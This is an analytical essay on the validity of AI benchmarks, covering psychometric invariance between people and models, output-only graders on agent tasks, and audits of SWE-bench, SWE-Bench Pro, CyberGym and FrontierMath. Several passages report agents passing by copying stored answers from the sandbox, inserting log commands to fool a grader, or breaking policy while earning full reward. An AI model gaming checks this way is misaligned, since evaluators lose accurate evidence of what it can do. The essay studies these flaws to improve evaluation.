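Social scientists use factor models, which they developed for people. These include a term for measurement error but leave out model size, which has no equivalent in human test-takers. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which describe how a language model gets better at predicting text as its developers increase its size, training data and computation. The improvement follows a power law, so each doubling reduces the prediction error by a roughly constant proportion. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues adapted this idea by using principal component analysis to condense many benchmark scores into a few "capability" numbers. They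 put these numbers into scaling laws in place of size to predict results on new tasks. But principal component analysis has no separate term for measurement error, so noise in the benchmark scores also affects the capability numbers. Kearns also finds that the main component is again a stand-in for size.

In his own "structured capabilities model", a language model's size influences its capabilities, and those capabilities produce its scores, apart from measurement error. He fitted all three kinds of model to a large sample of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, using subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems.

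Kearns reports that his model does better than the factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and that the dominant factor tracking size disappears. He also reports that its capability estimates predict scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than the scaling-law model's. The prediction result is more persuasive, because adding a variable that was bound to matter can improve the fit to old data, but accurate predictions on new benchmarks are harder to get by accident.

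In Kearns's model, size is one of the causes of ability, so a larger model may really be better at arithmetic. But he argues that researchers need to separate size from ability before they can tell whether an arithmetic benchmark measures anything more specific than size. That is difficult for many commercial models because their developers don't publish the number of parameters.

Kearns also hopes that combining many flawed benchmarks will give a good estimate of an ability, by the law of large numbers. This works for independent flaws, such as a wrong answer key in one benchmark and an ambiguous question in another, but not for flaws the benchmarks share, such as leaked answers. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) take a related approach to noise. They combine factor analysis with generalizability theory, a method for dividing the variation in scores among its sources,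 and apply both to more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

The review by Bean and colleagues is the largest survey of what benchmark makers do. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522, and 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. Each paper had to introduce a new or substantially modified benchmark and report how language models performed on it.

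The experts answered a set of questions about each paper, and a second expert independently reviewed a random sample of 46. Their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On a question with two possible answers, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.524 means the two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. With four possible answers, they would have agreed about 64% of the time. The shares below are therefore approximate.

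| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| All tasks come from convenience sampling | 12.3% |
| Convenience sampling is part of the strategy | Another 27.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Exact match is at least one of the metrics | 81.3% |
| Exact match is the only metric | 40.7% |
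| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares the benchmark with others on similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| The paper compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |

Convenience sampling means taking tasks from whatever dataset is easily available. Bean and colleagues give two figures for it that add up to 39.3%, but elsewhere they say 27.0% of benchmarks used it, so the total is uncertain.

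The low share for statistical tests is probably the easiest problem to fix. The 53.4% for evidence of validity is more worrying than it first appears, because the reviewers were generous and counted papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Similarly, a comparison with another benchmark is not necessarily convergent evidence, since a paper may only have pointed out that its own benchmark was larger.

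The review is of limited use for judging the agent benchmarks of 2026. It includes some early agent benchmarks, such as a set of shopping tasks on a mock website, but it stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its questions are also about what the benchmark papers report, so a reviewer could record that a benchmark used exact match without knowing whether an agent could find the stored answers in its sandbox. Finding that out requires running the benchmark or reading its code.

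### Giving human tests to language models

The third of papers that include a human baseline depend on measurement invariance, the assumption that a test relates to the ability in the same way for people and language models. Without it, a person and a model with equal scores may not have equal ability.

The factor model makes the assumption precise. Researchers fit it separately to each group and check three things, each stricter than the one before:

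- **Configural invariance:** the same items go with the same factors in both groups.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal, so a one-unit rise in ability has the same effect on the score in both groups.
- **Scalar invariance:** the item means, for test-takers at the same point on the ability scale, are equal too. Only then can researchers compare average scores.

Suppose each unit of ability adds 10 points to a test score (a loading of 10) for both people and language models. A person with zero ability scores 50, but a model with zero ability scores 65, perhaps because it saw similar questions in training. If both have an ability of 1, the person scores 60 and the model scores 75. Someone comparing only their scores would call the model superhuman, although the two are equally able.

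Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for this problem question by question. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and 40 mathematics questions from a university entrance exam with over 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. For each question, the researchers fitted

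log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G),

where R is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, students and chatbots of equal overall ability have the same chance of answering correctly. A non-zero β₂ gives one group an advantage, and a non-zero β₃ makes that advantage change with ability.

The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students and repeated the analysis 50 times. The method flagged no entrance exam questions in any of these runs. It was unreliable for a few chemistry questions, including one of the ten originally flagged, and those questions were also poor at separating strong students from weak ones.

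Students and chatbots had similar overall success rates in chemistry but succeeded on different questions. On a question about oxidation, 80% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 37% of the students'. On one that required reading a partial diagram of particles in a solution, 97% of the students' answers were correct, compared with 67% of the chatbots'. Two chemistry specialists concluded that the chatbots did well where formal rules settle the answer, and badly with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The overall success rates therefore don't show that the two groups had different strengths.

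The study has some weaknesses as a test of invariance. Its 120 chatbot attempts come from only six systems, and 20 runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students are. Zeinfeld and colleagues also warn that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training. They add that the method assumes each test measures roughly one ability, which may not be true of questions this varied.

### Where the structure breaks down

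The evidence against invariance is stronger for questionnaires about personality and attitudes, which researchers have given to language models more often. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two established personality questionnaires to people and three language models. They concluded that the questionnaires don't measure similar constructs in people and models, and that such constructs may not exist in the models at all. Dorner and colleagues (2023) found something similar, as summarised in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). The three models they tested tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The usual measure of whether answers are consistent with each other still gave good results, so a researcher who checked only that would have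 missed the problem.

In a later, larger study, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a set of personality and risk-taking measures, including behavioural tasks. According to the summary of their results in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, response bias (a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the question) accounted for 9–16% of the variance in people's answers and 81–90% in the models'.

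*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) shows how easily researchers can miss a failure of this kind. It tests whether language models can stand in for people in surveys about work, using four questionnaires with 68 questions in total. One part compares the factor structure of the models' answers with that of people's answers, on an index where 1 means the same pattern of loadings. For a questionnaire on engagement at work, random rearrangements of the data averaged 0.764, so the 37 models' average of 0.859 is a weaker match than it looks. Ten of the models did no better than chance. The models did reproduce the human structure of the work-performance questions. On all four questionnaires, though, the general factor explained more of the shared variance in the models' answers than in people's, by 0.08 to 0.12. The models gave similar answers on scales that people treat as different, which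 is a failure of discriminant evidence.

These questionnaires ask about attitudes and habits rather than abilities, and items such as "I feel strong at work" have no correct answer, unlike a question about oxidation. The results therefore don't automatically apply to mathematics or coding benchmarks. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, makes a more general argument that also covers ability tests. Test designers estimate loadings from a particular human population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model does not belong to that population. The construct may not transfer either, since human traits developed in people who have bodies and live in societies.

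*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that a model may pass tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, by retrieving a similar story from its training data. In one case it describes, a model's reasoning was intact, but it failed because it wouldn't commit to an answer without high certainty. The paper also cautions that a collapsed factor structure strongly suggests that even configural invariance may fail, but is not a formal test of invariance.

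Some researchers think requiring invariance is too strict. *GYROval* uses an index of "emancipative values" that the political scientist Christian Welzel created for human surveys, and Welzel rejects strict invariance. Sokolov found that only one part of this index is invariant even across countries. It would be odd to demand more of a comparison between people and models than researchers achieve between two groups of people. Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations of invariance distort the conclusions of human studies as well.

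Welzel's side has a reasonable case when the violations of invariance are small and the scores predict something outside the test. A comparison is much harder to defend when response bias accounts for over 80% of the variance in one group. An airline that only counts its agent's wrongful cancellations can ignore the dispute. But if it gives its agent and its human staff the same written policy exam and concludes from the scores that the agent understands the policy better, it needs invariance.

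## What a check of the output alone can and cannot establish

All the statistical methods in the previous section start from scores. On many agent benchmarks, a score is a count of verdicts from output-only graders. If the grader doesn't detect a difference between two attempts, analysing the verdicts won't reveal it.

### Same output, same verdict

The argument has four steps:

1. An output-only grader works out its verdict v from the output y and nothing else, so v = G(y) for some rule G.
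2. Suppose two attempts, a and b, end with the same output. Then G(y_a) = G(y_b), so both pass or both fail.
3. Suppose also that the agent consulted the policy in attempt a but not in attempt b. Anyone who treats a pass as proof that the agent consulted the policy, and a fail as proof that it didn't, is wrong about one of the two attempts.
4. The grader can therefore test a property of the process only where the output settles that property, meaning that all possible attempts with the same output either have it or lack it.

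Even a sophisticated grader can't distinguish two attempts that produce the same output if the output is all it checks. A model judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, but two attempts that produce that answer have the same chance of passing. The same limit applies to graders that use only part of the output. A test suite that runs a program on five inputs can't distinguish two programs that behave the same way on those five.

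In the invented airline benchmark, one customer bought a ticket three weeks ago and has no valid reason to cancel it. An agent could respond in several ways:

| What the agent does | Final database | Verdict | Did it apply the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy, looks up the date of purchase and refuses | Unchanged | Pass | Yes |
| Finds the answer file and refuses | Unchanged | Pass | No |
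| Misreads the policy as banning all cancellations of cheap tickets and refuses | Unchanged | Pass | No |
| Never replies | Unchanged | Pass | No |
| Cancels because the customer is upset | Booking cancelled | Fail | No |

A pass doesn't show that the agent applied the policy, because three agents that didn't apply it left the database in the same state as the one that did.

The database is enough to establish some facts about the process. The agent's tools can cancel a booking but can't restore one, so an unchanged booking proves that the agent never cancelled it, even briefly. (This would no longer follow if the airline added a rebooking tool.) When the customer is entitled to cancel, a cancelled booking proves that the agent used the cancellation tool on the right booking. But looking up a record doesn't change the database, so the database can't show whether the agent checked the date.

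Output checks can also catch failures that a reader of the transcript misses. In the τ²-bench trial where Im saw an agent cancel a reservation against the policy, the database comparison failed the agent, but a model judge that read the transcript of the polite conversation passed it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* claims that the check in the original τ-bench shows whether the agent understood the task and took the right actions in the right order. Trials on τ²-bench, which uses a similar check, give reason to doubt this. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three retail trials in which the agent changed the items in an order and then updated an address. The policy forbids that sequence, but the agent got full reward because the final database matched the expected one. In two more full-reward trials, the agent changed an address without first getting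 the customer's confirmation.

*Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing policies while an agent works, describes an airline task in which GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, received full credit even though it cancelled two reservations without the required check on whether the customer had already flown. *Soteria* also objects that the agent upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. This objection is less convincing, because an upgrade would normally show in the database, and the database's full match suggests that the benchmark's expected solution includes one.

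Such cases are fairly common. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), which found that 8–17% of the tool calls that changed data in the τ²-bench airline tasks violated the policy even though the final database matched. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which introduces a checker for agents' tool calls, counts 43 requirements in the airline policy and classifies 29 of them (67%) as depending on the conversation or on an earlier look-up. A database comparison catches a violation of these 29 only when it leads to a wrong result, as when an agent skips a look-up and cancels the wrong booking.

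### Building evidence of the process into the output

The main objection to this argument is that designers decide what counts as the output and can require it to include information about the process. The airline could require the agent to tell the customer the date of purchase and the rule that applies. An agent that never replied would then fail, and so would one that copied from a folder containing only databases.

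Security benchmarks use secret values that an agent can get only by a particular route. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes a similar change to a benchmark of attacks on web applications. For one type of attack, the old grader looked for a certain command in the database's log, so agents could pass by inserting the command where it never ran. The new grader requires data from a particular column of the database.

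The objection is correct, but it fits within step 4. A richer output establishes more about the process, but designers still have to ask what other processes could produce the same output. For example, an agent that states the date of purchase may have got it from the customer, and one that names the right rule may have decided to refuse for another reason and looked for a rule afterwards.

A second objection is that evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. Suppose agents that apply the policy pass 95% of the time and agents that don't apply it pass 5%. A pass is then 19 times as likely from an agent that applies the policy, and an airline could reasonably rely on several such passes. More tasks also help, because if a misreading of the policy gives the right result on half of all requests, an agent with that misreading has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent tasks.

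Testing an agent on 20 tasks instead of one helps rule out lucky passes, provided the tasks differ enough to expose a misreading. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on every task. An agent that copies from an exposed answer file will pass all 20, and its perfect score will look like stronger evidence than a single pass.

### Two ways for the reasoning to fail

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish outcome validity, which connects a pass to doing the task, from task validity, which connects doing the task to having the ability. Each is an "if and only if" condition and so contains two inferences, which gives four ways to go wrong:

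| Inference | Type of validity | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| It passed, so it did the task | Outcome | Unit tests miss an error in the agent's code |
| It did the task, so it will pass | Outcome | The grader rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format |
| It did the task, so it has the ability | Task | The agent found the answers in its sandbox |
| It has the ability, so it can do the task | Task | A website that the agent needs limits its requests |

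No real test meets this standard exactly, because capable agents sometimes make mistakes and weak ones sometimes succeed by luck. It makes more sense to treat both kinds of validity as matters of degree.

An output-only grader can have high outcome validity when the task is to produce a certain result. For example, a program can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, regardless of how the agent found them. Task validity is harder to achieve, because an ability such as applying a policy depends partly on how the agent reaches its result.

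Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on this distinction and added items on how benchmark makers report their results. For graders that compare states, the checklist covers whether the expected state allows for every acceptable result, whether the grader also checks things the agent should have left alone, and whether the state is complex enough that a trivial change can't match it. They applied the checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven, task validity in seven, and reporting in all ten.

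### An agent that does nothing

Their best-known example is a null agent on τ-bench, which returns immediately without looking anything up. It passes many of the tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In these tasks, the correct database at the end is the same as at the start, and the agent doesn't have to state any particular fact.

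This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 out of 50), while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. It behaves identically every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k and repeating the tasks doesn't expose it. It passed 6% of the retail tasks, where fewer requests call for a refusal. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the entire database. Because τ-bench checks for required facts anywhere in the agent's messages, this agent scored slightly higher, with 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

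Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about which kind of validity τ-bench lacks when it passes the null agent. In their introduction, they use the null agent as an example of poor task validity, because it passes without knowing any airline rules. But in their detailed assessment, they give τ-bench full marks on every task-validity item and classify the flaw under outcome validity. Which classification is right depends on how one defines the task. If the task is to leave the booking unchanged, the null agent completed it, so the task is a poor test of the intended ability. If the task is to answer the customer correctly, the grader was wrong to pass an agent that didn't do so.

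The null agent's 38% also makes other scores on the benchmark harder to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the same 50 airline tasks with one scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30% and DeepSeek R1 10%, and at least seven of the 14 scored below the null agent. Those seven or more models were still at least as useful as the null agent, which does nothing and so can never complete a booking or a permitted cancellation. An agent that scores 38% might have passed all 19 refusal tasks and failed everything else, or failed all 19 and completed 19 of the other 31 tasks. Separate scores for the two groups of tasks would distinguish these cases.

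Benchmark makers could find this kind of problem with little effort by running a null agent before they publish. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found a trivial baseline reported for only one, GAIA.

Later versions of τ-bench changed many tasks but kept much of the approach. The airline reward in τ²-bench still depends on the final database and the facts the agent had to communicate. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of ambiguous policies, reports that 29 of the 50 airline tasks were revised for τ³-bench. The fixes it examines changed the simulated customer's instructions or the expected actions and left the policies unchanged. Such revisions can improve individual tasks, but as long as the grader checks only the database and the required facts, a null agent will pass any task that requires neither a database change nor a stated fact.

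### From the pass rate to the true success rate

If evaluators know how often a grader makes mistakes, they can try to correct a score. They need four quantities:

- **π** is the true success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did the task.
- **s** is the share of those attempts that pass.
- **f** is the share of the remaining attempts, in which the agent didn't do the task, that pass anyway.
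- **p** is the observed pass rate.

Attempts that did the task contribute sπ to the pass rate, and attempts that didn't contribute f(1 − π). Adding them gives

p = sπ + f(1 − π) = f + (s − f)π,

and solving for the true success rate gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f).

Grading errors can cause two agents to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose agents A and B each make 2,000 attempts, and the grader passes 95% of each agent's successful attempts. It also wrongly passes 5% of A's failed attempts and 20% of B's.

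| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (π) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Attempts that did the task | 1,000 | 900 |
| Of these, passes (s = 0.95) | 950 | 855 |
| Attempts that didn't do the task | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Of these, passes (f = 0.05 for A, 0.20 for B) | 50 | 220 |
| Observed pass rate (p) | 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.50 | 1,075 / 2,000 = 0.5375 |

Agent B scores higher although it did the task less often. An evaluator who knows each agent's f can recover the true rates. For B, the true rate is (0.5375 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.45.

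### When the correction fails

The correction is least reliable when f differs between agents and the evaluator doesn't know by how much. If the evaluator measures f = 0.05 on agent A and assumes it also applies to B, B's corrected rate is (0.5375 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 0.54, which is slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected score. A shared correction also can't fix a wrong ranking, because when the same s and f are used for both agents and s is greater than f, the agent with the higher pass rate always gets the higher corrected rate.

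The airline results show that one agent's value of f can be badly wrong for another. If doing nothing never counts as doing the task, the null agent has π = 0, so its pass rate of 0.38 is its value of f. Using that value for DeepSeek R1, with s = 0.95, gives (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.95 − 0.38), or about −0.49, which is impossible for a success rate. DeepSeek R1 presumably fails in other ways, for example by making a change the customer isn't entitled to, and the grader catches those failures.

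An agent's f depends partly on which tasks it fails, because some tasks are much easier to pass by accident than others. It also depends on how the agent behaves when it can't do a task. An agent that looks for shortcuts will usually have a higher f than one that gives up.

The corrected success rate is less reliable when a grader passes bad attempts almost as often as good ones. If the grader passes a fraction s of good attempts and f of bad ones, the correction multiplies any error in the measured pass rate by 1/(s − f). With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the factor is about 1.1, but with f = 0.75 it is 5, so an error of two percentage points becomes ten. If s equals f, the pass rate contains no information about success.

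It is usually safer to review a random sample of each agent's own attempts, both passes and fails. If q is the share of an agent's passes that didn't do the task, and r is the share of its fails that did, then

π = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r.

This can be done without assuming that agents share an error rate, but the reviewers must have more information than the grader had and agree on what counts as doing the task.

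### The right crash from the wrong flaw

The distinction between q and f matters for CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on past security flaws in open-source software. In the main version (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *CyberGym*), the agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's code before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs this input on the program from before and after the fix, using tools that stop a program when they detect a memory error. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the new one.

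Comparing the outputs of the two versions can provide information about the cause of the crash. Wang and colleagues conclude that if an input passes, it accurately reproduces the specific flaw. *CyberFactory* (2026), which reports results on CyberGym, claims that the comparison "rules out inputs that crash for incidental reasons".

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found that an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the new one doesn't necessarily trigger the flaw specified in the task. Developers may have fixed several flaws between the two versions, and an input that triggers any of them can pass. In one task, the agent had to trigger a flaw in the way HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text, reads a certain type of font table. Its input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the font code. The input passed because the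 new version also included a separate fix for that flaw. The agent could test its inputs only on the old version, so it couldn't have known that this one would pass.

Ding and Wu examined one complete run by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They first compared each passing input's crash report with the report for the intended flaw, and counted the input as a hit if both showed the same type of crash and the same last few steps in the program's code. For most of the remaining crashes, a second language model traced the cause in the code. Ding and Wu judged that 1,187 of the 1,286 passing inputs triggered the intended flaw and 89 triggered another one. They had too little evidence to classify the other ten. Counting only the 1,187 lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

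Therefore q, the share of passes that came from the wrong flaw, is about 7%. Excluding cases with too little evidence, 89 of the 285 attempts that failed to trigger the intended flaw still passed, so f is much higher, at 31%. GLM-5.3's score is fairly accurate mainly because the model usually triggers the intended flaw. If a weaker model had the same f but triggered the intended flaw only 20% of the time, more than half of its passes would be false.

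These figures are uncertain because nobody has independently checked the model's verdicts on the causes of the crashes. The agent also isn't always at fault when it passes with the wrong flaw. In 110 tasks, Ding and Wu found that the description and the fix both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. Of the 70 passes on those tasks, 28 were for another flaw, and the agent may have been following its instructions. The clearest accidental passes are 39 of the 1,052 passes (3.7%) on tasks where they found no inconsistency.

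Wang and colleagues had themselves noticed that agents triggered the wrong flaws with 759 inputs, which crashed the newer version of a program. The grader rejects those inputs, so they didn't raise any agent's score.

CyberGym has a problem with outcome validity that a better output check could reduce. The input file determines which flaw is triggered, but the grader checks only whether each version of the program crashed. Ding and Wu learned more from the same file by reading the crash reports, without examining how the agent wrote it.

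### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A code submission can also pass its tests and still need a lot of work. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 measured this on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave the tasks to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic. The agent couldn't see the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. It passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points).

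METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge unchanged. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the contrast between 38% and zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

The review found that all four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation. One was missing core functionality, a fault the developers' tests should have caught, so it was a false pass even if the task was only to make the feature work. METR estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks in this set. The researchers made these estimates without the original developers and describe them as very rough. Both projects have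 unusually high standards, so the same code might be acceptable elsewhere.

METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), asked maintainers instead. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the submissions that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may differ for current ones.

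If that share applied to an agent with a score of 60%, about 30% of its attempts would pass the tests and also be fit to merge. The score could still be an accurate measure of something narrower, how often the agent makes failing tests pass. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their code after a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would.

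## Correct work that fails the check

The maintainers in METR's study turned down code that had passed its tests. The opposite error, a false rejection, occurs when a grader fails an attempt that did the task. This usually happens because the grader requires something the instructions don't mention. A test may call a function by the name the original developer gave it, check for exact wording in an error message, or accept only one design where several would work.

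In the pass-rate formula p = sπ + f(1 − π), false rejections lower s, the share of successful attempts that pass. A perfect agent has a true success rate π of 1, so its pass rate is s.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and in 20 of them the tests require a function name that the instructions don't give. An agent that solves every task but has only a one-in-ten chance of picking the right name will score 80 + 20 × 0.1 = 82 on average. Readers would probably take the missing 18 points for a lack of ability. A second agent is just as good at writing software, but it saw the finished projects in its training data and picks the right name nine times in ten. It will average 80 + 20 × 0.9 = 98. The two scores differ by 16 points only because the second agent is more likely to pick the required names.

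### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tests that reject correct solutions. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In an audit published in February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI reported that many faults remained.

The audit covered only the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that o3, an OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

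| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task with narrow tests is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution without a function of that name fails with an import error. A task with wide tests is to fix a fault in `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library. The original developer fixed three faults in the function at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

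OpenAI reports that the flawed tests "reject functionally correct submissions", although some second-hand accounts say that they accept wrong answers. OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed. Because a test that accepts bad code makes a problem easier to pass, this selection made false rejections much easier to find than false passes. The audit therefore gives little evidence about how often SWE-bench Verified passes bad code.

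The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 418/500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so agents could have gained less than three more points.

That ceiling isn't firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software might have added a parameter with that name. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions from memory. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models'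 exposure to it during training, stopped reporting scores, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which its makers also took from the history of real software projects. The best models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation, which had lasted about five months.

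An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and counted 249. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which is not a share of the whole benchmark. Both calculations count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound.

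OpenAI's count of "broken" tasks includes more than false rejections. Correct work can fail because the tests are too strict, or because the description omits what the tests enforce or points to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two. But OpenAI also counted tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The agent review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4%.

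Subtracting those tasks leaves roughly 23–25% of the benchmark where correct work is likely to fail. An agent that failed all of this group and passed everything else would score 75–77%, but a real model scored 80.3%. That model must therefore have passed some tasks in this group, through a lucky guess, knowledge of the original code or some other route.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks score, so it has an interest in blaming the tests. Independent checks also found many faults, though in different proportions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, based partly on Claude's analysis. The audit often found tests that were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. Another task has a test that requires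 wrong behaviour, because it expects the program to report that 3 is one of the values 5, 3.14159 and 4. A commenter on the post who had audited the whole set considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The audits' results may differ partly because they picked their tasks differently. OpenAI filtered tasks using records of failed attempts, which reveal strict tests more readily than lenient ones.

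### Wrong answers in the answer key

False rejections also occur in mathematics, where a question may have only one right answer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a script compares the answer with the stored solution. If the stored solution is wrong, a correct answer will fail the check.

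Epoch AI had originally re-reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the final figure was 42% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350.

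If all 147 errors had caused false rejections, a perfect mathematician would have scored 203/350, or 58%, on the old version. Epoch AI doesn't say how many did, but *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version, with Claude Fable 5 leading at 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

The ranking of the models stayed similar, which makes sense if the errors lowered every model's s by about the same amount. A model can memorize the name `get_annotation` from a public project, but it is unlikely to produce the same wrong number as an unpublished answer key.

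A single fault can still matter on a small benchmark. FrontierMath's hardest tier had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one of them in January 2026. Regrading old answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch AI also found that a public problem was worded wrongly, and that several models had correctly answered the question as written rather than the one its author intended.

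### One past solution as the standard

Epoch AI could correct its answer key because each problem has a definite answer. Most programming tasks have many acceptable solutions. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, in *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (June 2026), argue that false rejections are a consequence of how coding benchmarks are built. They work at Tessl, a company with products for coding agents. Their argument about tests goes roughly as follows:

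1. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed the problem.
2. Those tests reflect how one developer divided up the work, including which functions exist and what inputs they take.
3. The construct is whether the agent solved the problem, so the developer's solution is only a proxy for it.
4. The proxy is fair if the instructions are so precise that any good agent would make the same choices.
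5. Instructions are rarely that precise in practice, and developers often ask agents to make design choices themselves.
6. The benchmark therefore rewards agents for resembling one past solution.

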